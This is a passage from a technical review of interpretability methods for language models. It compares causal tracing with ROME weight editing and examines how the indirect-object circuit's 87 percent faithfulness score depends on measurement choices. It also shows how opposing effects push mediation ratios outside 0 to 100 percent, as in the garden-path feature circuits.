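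Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, or 47 percent of the total. The strong effect at this earlier site was a new finding, while Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Restoring MLP outputs at the earlier site recovered up to 6.6 points (35 percent), compared with 1.6 points (9 percent) for attention. The shares of different layers overlap, because the residual stream at layer 15 already contains what the earlier layers added.

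A further experiment tested whether this recovery required the MLPs by restoring an activation as before while freezing that token's MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring them in higher layers worked about as well as before. The information from the lowest layers therefore seems to pass through the middle MLPs.

Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLPs store facts. On their account, an MLP receives a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of that subject, and attention heads in later layers copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

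To test the account, they developed an editing method called ROME, which treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory. The matrix turns a "key" k, which represents the subject, into a "value" Wk, which represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

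where k* is the key for the Space Needle and C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, close to where the tracing results peaked. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

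### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Tracing results and editing success can agree on average even if tracing can't identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact. For example, tracing might point to layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another, while both are easiest to edit at layer 6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares tracing results with editing success for each fact separately.

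They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it already knew. For each fact and layer, they calculated

tracing effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

where P is the probability of the true answer. This is the proportion mediated, with the pure indirect effect in the numerator. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the highest value across the tokens in the prompt.

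They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. Their main measure of success was the rise in the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, this score should be higher at layers with a larger tracing effect.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 percent.

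The 94.7 percent figure overstates how much the choice of layer mattered. The average edit score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, where the reported prediction errors imply it was close to zero. Most of the variance is therefore the difference between the last layer and all the others, so there is very little variation for tracing to predict among the layers where editing works. But tracing did only slightly better on measures with more room to vary. For success on rephrased prompts, the layer alone explained 27.9 percent of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3 percent.

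Hase and colleagues also considered whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit, because tracing restores a true answer while ROME inserts a false one. They tried four other editing problems, using ROME, a version of it that spreads the edit over several layers, and ordinary training restricted to one or five layers. The table shows some of the results.

| Aim of the edit | Method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
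|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert the answer the model gives to the noisy prompt | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the true answer | Training five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Get the true answer from the noisy prompt | Training five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last problem is the most similar to tracing because it uses the same noisy input and the same target. It also produced the largest improvement, 3.2 percentage points. Even there, a researcher would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

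The result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. They also checked whether facts were spread over so many layers that any edit would hit part of them. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, adding tracing raised the explained variance in editing success only from 92.7 to 92.9 percent.

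### Storage, use and editability

One reply is that tracing and editing concern different properties of a network. Tracing restores activations, so it measures which activations carry a fact to the answer on a particular prompt. Which weights store the fact and where a change in the weights can produce a new answer are separate questions. Hase and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they still consider tracing informative about where a model carries factual information, and they note that ROME works better on average at the token that tracing identified.

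One layer can contribute more to an effect than another without being a better place to edit, as a toy example shows. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", layer 15 adds 1, and no other component contributes. Restoring layer 5 recovers 75 percent of the effect, and restoring layer 15 recovers 25 percent. Now suppose an edit can make either layer add 10 to the logit of "Paris" on top of what it already does. Editing either layer then makes "Paris" win by 6.

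In this example, the tracing shares predict the effect of deleting a layer's contribution, which lowers the logit difference by 3 or 1 depending on the layer. In their erasure experiment, Hase and colleagues instead searched for any change in a layer's weights that made the true answer less probable, and a layer can do this by writing something new that counteracts the other layers. They suggest that edits in general may override information that other layers have accumulated. Under this hypothesis, many layers are capable of storing a given fact, but only some happen to store it.

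Their experiments therefore refute the narrow prediction that a high share restored at a layer indicates how well a different intervention, editing the weights, will work there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly describes failures of model editing as a predictable result of assuming, without testing, that a causal effect measured in one setting carries over to another.

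Another reply is that the tests of editing were too easy. An edit can change the answer to one prompt while other prompts still draw out the old fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested edits with multiple-choice questions as well as the original wording. They also retrained the edited models on half of the facts they had removed, to see whether the other half came back.

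They compared causal tracing and similar methods, which measure only a component's effect on the output, with a search for the layers that look up facts. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they first found the components that directly write the answer, then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components. They suspected that output-based methods favour the components that write the answer, so an edit there would leave the fact in earlier layers, where the model could still retrieve it for other prompts.

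Guo and colleagues edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they used output-based methods to choose where to edit, the edits often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers were more robust when the models were tested with multiple-choice questions or retrained. This supports Hase and colleagues' doubts about using tracing to decide where to edit, but it also shows that localization can help when it identifies what a component does, and not only how much of the output that component restores.

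### Whether a successful edit shows the location

Researchers have also often reasoned in the other direction, taking a successful edit to a component as evidence that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted those activations in the direction of the true answers. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

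The comparison depended on how well Wang and Veitch could edit each set of heads. The method calculated the shift from the same activations it used to choose the heads, so the shift may have worked poorly on the others. They replaced it with a small change trained on pairs of true and false answers and restricted to the heads being tested. With this better edit, editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well.

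Wang and Veitch then tried 24 heads one at a time. Any one of five was enough to match the full training, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If any of several components is enough to change a behaviour, changing it through one of them cannot show that the behaviour is located there. The originally chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, so Wang and Veitch allow that those heads may be special in some way that doesn't help control what the model writes.

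### Localization and editing since 2025

In more recent experiments, how well tracing predicted edit success varied from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models, LLaDA and Dream, that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had declined. Faulty tracing is unlikely to explain the difference, because two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models. Even the 0.98 correlation comes from comparing whole layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so it doesn't show that tracing could identify the best layer for an individual fact.

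Tracing may not give a fact a single location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the layer identified for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris was 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the Space Needle, two prompts that differed only in using "is located in downtown" or "you can find" gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few examples rather than a systematic test, but they suggest a problem for any method that has to choose one layer for an edit that should work under every wording.

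*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were stable across examples of a task but overlapped substantially between tasks, so editing a component for one task could affect others. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Working with smaller units may still help with editing. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), a method that selected individual neurons changed fewer unrelated facts than earlier methods based on causal tracing.

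Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the six consecutive layers with the largest summed indirect effect. Its tracing results peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. In Qwen3, the peak moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model is trained to follow instructions. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to choose which layers to edit for each form of a rule. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and verbal descriptions peak in layers 2 to 4, and those for particular instances peak in layers 13 to 15.

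*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with a crude default, editing the last three layers, in Gemma3, a model that handles images and text. Edits succeeded 95.2 percent of the time in the traced layers and 94.8 percent in the last three. Tracing scored about 4 points higher on one of two measures of generalisation, but 2.4 points lower on one of two measures of whether unrelated knowledge stayed intact.

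Other researchers choose layers using gradients, which measure how the model's output or error would respond to small changes. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a method that uses gradients for both the old fact and the new one. This measurement is closer to the planned edit than tracing, which uses only the old fact. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that training changes which components matter, so a location found beforehand may be out of date afterwards. In its experiments, gradient-based methods better anticipated which components would matter in the updated model.

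All these comparisons lack an independent record of where a model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that judging one localization method by another's results would be circular, because it would measure only whether the two agree. It instead chooses the weights that will store a piece of knowledge before training the model on it, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds those weights. This tests claims about storage, but whether those weights are also the best place to edit is a separate question.

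*Human Interventions as Labels* (October 2026) used records of people stepping in to correct an AI agent to find the computations behind its mistakes. It then compared editing those computations with training the agent to imitate the corrections. Across five families of models, none of the low-compute measurements it tested could predict before training which approach would work better. The better approach could differ even between two random seeds of the same model.

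## The indirect object circuit and its 87 percent

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the best-known faithfulness score, 87 percent, for a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later tested the same heads in the same model on the names task and got 61 percent, so the gap comes from how the researchers measured the circuit.

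### The task and the heads

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary, who receives the flowers, is the indirect object. They built prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

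A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the one left. According to Wang and colleagues, the model does much the same with seven classes of attention head.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
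| Induction | 4 | Do the same by using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, use these signals to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job if someone ablates them |

They found the classes by working backwards from the output. They first patched each head's direct path to the logits, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names, to see which heads mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on.

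Wang and colleagues also tested what each class of head does. If a name mover attends only to one name, that name is among the five tokens it promotes most in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The S-inhibition heads seem to send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. When the researchers patched in activations that reversed the position signal, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they reversed both signals, it fell to −3.16, so the logit for "John" exceeded the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had originally trailed it. These experiments are evidence about how the circuit works, but the 87 percent is calculated without them.

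### Computing the 87 percent

To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three different names. They calculated a separate average for each template and each position in the sentence, so that an activation from a verb was never averaged with one from a noun. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. A duplicate token head, for example, kept its normal activation at the second "John" and received an average elsewhere. The circuit makes up 1.1 percent of all pairs of heads and positions. They left the MLPs in place to recompute their outputs.

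With only the circuit working normally, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The score is therefore

3.10 / 3.56 = 87 percent

Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. This probably matters little here, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, to roughly zero.

The MLPs are necessary for the task, but the score does not measure their contribution. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

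### Heads that oppose the right answer and heads that replace others

The two negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). They attend to the right name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so limits its loss when it is wrong.

Leaving these two heads out raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, or 114 percent of the full model's. This is the circuit version of inconsistent mediation. A researcher who wanted the highest score would drop both heads, although they are among those with the strongest direct effect on the answer. A circuit that wrongly omits some heads that help and some that oppose can also score near 100 percent, because the two errors offset each other.

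The backup name movers cause a different problem, because they can make ablation understate how much a component does in the intact network. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, which write the answer, in the full model, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. Some that had contributed slightly to the right answer now contributed much more, and the negative heads reduced the logit difference less. One of them, 10.7, even began to increase it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

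The eight backup heads are those outside the other classes whose effect after the ablation exceeded 2 percent, a threshold Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. One of the last two writes against the name it attends to.

### Completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues did not want to rely on faithfulness alone. In an OR gate, a circuit with only one of the two routes already scores 100 percent. They therefore added a test of completeness. For any set K of heads in the circuit, one ablates K in both the circuit C and the full model M and compares the scores:

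incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. In the OR example, let K be the circuit's only route. Removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still has the other route, so F differs greatly between the two.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the differences between the circuit and the full model were small. They then searched for sets with larger differences by building each set one head at a time, always adding the head from a random sample that increased the difference most. This search found differences of up to 3.09, which happens to be 87 percent of the original logit difference. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Such mixtures are hard to interpret, so the test showed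 that the account was incomplete but not what was missing.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the main circuit, and its logit difference was within 0.1, or about 3 percent, of the full model's. By faithfulness alone it is the better circuit, probably partly because leaving out the negative heads raises the score, although leaving out the backups lowers it. But when random sets or whole classes of heads were ablated in both the simpler circuit and the full model, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. When a search picked the sets that made this gap largest, the simpler circuit and the main one did about equally badly.

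The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it noticeably changes the circuit's score after some set of other heads has been removed. A backup head can therefore pass, because its contribution appears only after the name movers are gone. With all three name movers removed, the circuit still had a logit difference of 2.11, and removing six of the backups one after another reduced it to 0.81. Every head passed, though the weakest two changed the score by only 0.04, or about 1 percent of the full model's score.

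In this test, the intact circuit scores 2.62, which would be 74 percent of the full model's score instead of 87 percent. The circuit's score depends on the set of prompts used for averaging, so a different set might explain the discrepancy.

The definitions of completeness and minimality both have odd consequences. Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme, point out that the completeness test only removes heads, so it cannot test whether adding one would improve the circuit. The empty set also counts as a possible K, so any unfaithful circuit is incomplete. They object to minimality with the example of a network in which one component does the whole task and two others always output +1 and −1. Removing either constant alone ruins the result, so all three components pass the minimality test, although removing both constants together changes nothing.

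Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set stricter tests, and the indirect object circuit failed all three of them:

- The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- Once researchers knock out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
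- Removing any connection in the circuit should do more damage than removing a connection from a random path that researchers have added to it.

They could remove about 20 percent of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. As they removed more, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They link these changes to components such as the negative heads. The third test is harder to pass than Wang and colleagues' minimality test because each connection has to beat a comparison group, while a head in the earlier test needed only one favourable set K.

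### The same circuit under other measurements

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied how they measured its faithfulness. They report the direction of each change below.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position instead of selected ones | Lower |
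| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than for "Mary and John … John" |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described which heads send information to which others, but they tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Each head inside the circuit still sent its output to every later head, including along connections that the proposed circuit doesn't contain, so the 87 percent was measured on a network with more connections than the published diagram. When Miller and colleagues also ablated those extra connections, at the selected positions, the median score rose well above 100 percent and the average was close to 150 percent. They found this concerning because this setting best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it.

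The score rose steadily as the set of prompts used for averaging grew. Averaging over about four prompts reproduced the published figure. With so few prompts, the average probably still contains traces of particular names, which can push the network towards specific wrong answers. A larger set removes those traces, so the 87 percent partly reflects noise in the activations that replaced the other heads.

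The last row of the table involves the same arithmetic that makes the proportion mediated unstable. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 percent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 150, gives 112.5 percent. The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model barely prefers one name over the other.

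The scores for individual prompts varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have a small spread, because otherwise very high and very low scores may be cancelling out in the average.

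They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With averages over prompts of the same form, the circuit only has to determine which name to give. Ablating with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the heads that compute it.

They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it, so its workings are fully known. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zeroing destroys the information, so the connection has to stay in. There are two correct circuits for one program, and a researcher cannot choose between them without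 deciding whether working out the position is part of the task. (With trained networks, researchers who search for a circuit under different settings also end up with different circuits.)

### Later accounts of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare components. Later work found that much of the compensation may not require them.

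*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the negative head 10.7 on ordinary web text. The head attends to earlier occurrences of whatever token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. When researchers deleted everything else the head does, 76.9 percent of its effect remained. Copy suppression helps explain why ablating the name movers does so little damage. Once they stop promoting "Mary", the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, and 10.7 suppresses it less. The weaker suppression offsets some of the lost support.

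Another source of compensation is the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If ablating a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) demonstrated this with a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where only the rescaling could have compensated. It also found self-repair so noisy that it would be extremely difficult to summarise in one figure.

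Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup heads do not switch on when the name movers fail. They paired each prompt with one in which the two names had changed places, then moved the activations of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from one prompt's values to the other's. They call the position along this line the dose, λ. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway, where the name movers favour neither name, and −1 when the swap is complete. A head that switched on in an emergency should stay level and then jump. They instead found that most later heads follow a straight line:

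contribution to the right answer = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the head contributes when the name movers favour neither name, and γ is how much its contribution changes with their signal. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come late enough to respond, seven fit the line, all with negative γ. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, so reducing the name movers' signal from 1 to 0 raises its contribution by 0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, for one of the backups. On this account, the heads already depend on the name movers in the intact model, and an ablation only makes that dependence visible.

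The account suggests another reason why scores based on averages are hard to interpret. Replacing the name movers' activations with an average puts them near λ = 0 on average, but the dose varies from prompt to prompt. For head 9.6, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1, where the linear relationship no longer holds, on 40 percent of prompt pairs.

The evidence is limited to ten heads in one small model. Two of the backups showed no measurable response. The second negative head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became straight only when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7. They tested the line on intermediate doses, which shows that the response is smooth but does not rule out other smooth curves. When they left the intact model's measurements out of the fit, two of the responding heads no longer passed their test, and a head that the name movers cannot influence passed it.

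Other recent experiments fit the idea that negative heads account for much of the compensation. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablated the name movers, backups and negative heads in different combinations and tried to predict the results. Of the three possible interactions between these groups, the one between name movers and negative heads improved the predictions most. *ObserverBench* (2026) also reproduced the backup behaviour by ablating whole groups, so the effect is not in doubt, but its explanation and the meaning of the label "backup" have changed.

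The account of GPT-2 small may not carry over to other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) searched three models, with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, for the head whose ablation most weakened the preference for the right name. In all three, this head attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Suppression therefore helps these models get the right answer, whereas heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small suppress the right answer.

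### The case for the score

Wang and colleagues published the prompts, the type of average, the positions and the formula. These details make the 87 percent a test of the specific claim that the average logit difference stays close to the full model's when these heads work normally at these positions and all other heads output their averages. Other researchers could repeat the test, and Miller and colleagues could trace changes in the score to particular choices because they knew the original ones. A score of 150 percent for a narrower set of connections does not refute the original claim, which was about heads. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to describe the procedure precisely and to say which task the circuit is supposed to perform, and they do not propose giving up such scores.

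Shi and colleagues tested the claim by comparing the circuit with random ones. The circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the full model, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out random connections from the rest of the network. The circuit fails the strict tests, but its score is far from what an arbitrary selection of parts would get.

Wang and colleagues tested their account of the mechanism separately from the score. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should make it less accurate. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Inserting a sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, had no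 such effect, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. But they derived the prediction from what the heads do, which a list of 26 heads and a percentage would not have shown.

Researchers now use the circuit to check other methods. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) built tests from the order in which information moves through it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls the task the most replicated in circuit discovery and compares the heads that six search algorithms select with the published classes. The comparison is meant to confirm that the algorithms find the right components and not just any high-scoring circuit. It depends on the published list being right, and Miller and colleagues warn that it can mislead if the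 algorithm uses a different ablation from the one used to produce the list. For example, an algorithm that leaves out the negative heads may have missed them, or it may have been searching for the circuit with the highest logit difference.

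## Circuits that score 348 percent, and an agent step that mediates four thirds of its effect

In GPT-2 small, leaving out two heads that oppose the right answer raised the score of the names circuit to 114 percent. Other ratios fall much further outside the range from 0 to 100 percent. In studies of people, sampling noise in the total effect can push a ratio outside that range. But even a perfectly measured ratio can fall outside it if parts of the effect work against each other.

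### When direct and indirect effects oppose

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tutor adds 10 marks directly but makes the pupil complacent, so she studies two hours less at home. Each hour of study is worth 3 marks. The direct effect is +10, the indirect effect is −6 and the total effect is +4, so the proportion mediated is −6/4, or −150 percent. If she instead studies four hours less, the indirect effect is −12 and the total effect is −2, so the proportion mediated is −12/−2, or 600 percent.

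When the two effects have opposite signs, the proportion is negative if the direct effect is larger and above 100 percent if the indirect effect is larger. Romanescu (2026), in *Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference*, gives the same warning about a formula for the proportion's exact distribution. The percentage's size depends mostly on how nearly the two effects cancel. Here the effect through home study is only 1.2 times the size of the tutor's direct effect, but the proportion is 600 percent, which makes home study sound overwhelmingly important.

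In 2000, the psychologists David MacKinnon, Jennifer Krull and Chondra Lockwood explained that adjusting for an ordinary mediator makes the estimated effect of the cause smaller, whereas adjusting for a suppressor makes it larger. If the pupil studies two hours less, for example, adjusting for hours of study raises the tutor's effect from 4 marks to 10. *Association of CDH13 Genotypes/Haplotypes with Circulating Adiponectin Levels*, a genetic study of metabolic health, treats such an increase as a sign of suppression.

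*Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale*, a study of a psychological questionnaire, reports that emotional organisation had a direct effect of 0.21 on physical disharmony, an indirect effect of −0.07 and a total effect of 0.14. The proportion mediated would be −50 percent, but the three effects are easier to understand without it.

Direct and mediated effects can cancel almost completely. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels* examined variants of a gene that affects the level of SAA, a blood protein. People with more SAA also had more of another protein, CRP. Yet the estimated total effects of the variants on CRP were −0.002, −0.006, −0.006 and 0.054, none significant. The study attributes this to direct effects that were about as large as the mediated ones and opposite in sign.

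A simpler explanation may be that inflammation raises both proteins. Someone whose gene variant raises SAA needs less inflammation to reach a given SAA level, and so tends to have less CRP than other people at that level. Adjusting for SAA could then produce a negative direct effect even if the gene has no direct influence on CRP. Opposite signs in observational data are therefore weak evidence for two opposing mechanisms.

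### The garden-path circuits

A garden-path sentence leads the reader to expect one structure but turns out to have another. Most readers of "The guitarist knew the song" take the song to be what he knew, but the sentence could continue "was too long". Similarly, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, in which case the bill is what he signed, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause.

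*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) looks for circuits that decide between such continuations, mainly in Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model. The circuits consist of features instead of whole heads or neurons. To get features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "the" or the subject of a clause.

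Hanna and Mueller estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference between the two continuations. They kept the features whose effect in either direction exceeded a threshold. They then set the other features to zero, but left those in the earliest layers intact because a detector for a word that occurs in only one sentence rarely passes the threshold. They calculated a baseline-corrected faithfulness score from the resulting logit difference. They repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google.

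| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

The score of 3.48 means the circuit alone moves the logit difference 3.48 times as far from the stripped network's value as the full model does, so the features outside the circuit must account for −248 percent of the full model's shift. Hanna and Mueller concluded that the circuit probably lacks many important features that favour the garden-path reading. When they lowered the threshold to admit more features, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and thousands in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand.

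If features oppose one another, we would expect a circuit's score to approach 100 percent unevenly as the circuit grows. Suppose a network has four components that contribute +5, −4, +3 and −2 to the logit difference, for a total of 2. If a researcher adds them to the circuit in order of size, the circuit's logit difference is 5, then 1, 4 and 2, and its score is 250 percent, then 50, 200 and 100. The three-component circuit includes the whole two-component circuit, but its score is further from 100 percent.

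Other evidence makes opposing features plausible. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features that Hanna and Mueller labelled as favouring each reading were active, so the model seems to represent both readings at once. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in Pythia-1b, a larger model of the same family, when it chooses between singular and plural verbs. Some neurons near the output promote the correct verb form, and others seem to oppose it.

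If the circuit overshoots because the missing features favour the comma, then all the features together must push the model towards "was", compared with the stripped network. Since the full model prefers the comma after "signed the bill", this explanation requires the stripped network to prefer it even more strongly. We can't tell from the score whether it does, because the score is the same whether the circuit and the full model both move towards "was" or both move towards the comma.

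The circuit may also be missing some features because Hanna and Mueller selected features by their effect on the difference between two probabilities, but scored the circuit on the difference between two logits. The same change in a logit changes a very small probability much less than a moderate one, so a threshold based on probabilities could exclude features that act mainly on the less probable word, even if they strongly affect the score.

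Hanna and Mueller took the scores as a sign that they had not found the whole mechanism, but they still tested their labels for the circuits' features by changing those features. In the "signed the bill" sentences, they switched on the features that detect subjects at the word "bill", switched off those that detect objects, and moved the signal for the end of the clause to "signed". Pythia-70m then preferred "was" to the comma on average. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The result held on almost 8,000 sentences of each type, although they had found the features using only 24. So a circuit scoring 348 percent contained features whose labels correctly predicted the effect of an intervention.

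### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

A second possible cause of the 3.48 is the order of operations in Hanna and Mueller's formula, which calculates a faithfulness ratio for each sentence and then averages the ratios. They attribute this definition to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, but that paper averages the logit differences over all sentences and then divides once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also divides one average by another.

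The choice also affected the names circuit's score. The table uses three made-up sentences to show how much the two methods' results can differ. Each effect is the change in logit difference relative to the stripped network.

| Sentence | Effect in the full model | Effect in the circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
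| Average | 1.02 | 0.70 | 3.7 |

The mean of the ratios is 3.7, or 370 percent, while the ratio of the means is 0.70/1.02, or 69 percent. The circuit recovers only about half of the effect on the first two sentences. The 370 percent comes almost entirely from the third, where the full model's effect is only 0.05. If that effect were −0.05 instead, the mean of the ratios would be about −297 percent and the ratio of the means would be 71 percent.

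The ratio of the means is also an average of the three ratios, but it weights each sentence by the full model's effect on it. The third sentence gets less than 2 percent of the weight under this method and a third under the other. The exact gap is

mean of ratios − ratio of means = −Cov(ratio, full effect) / mean full effect

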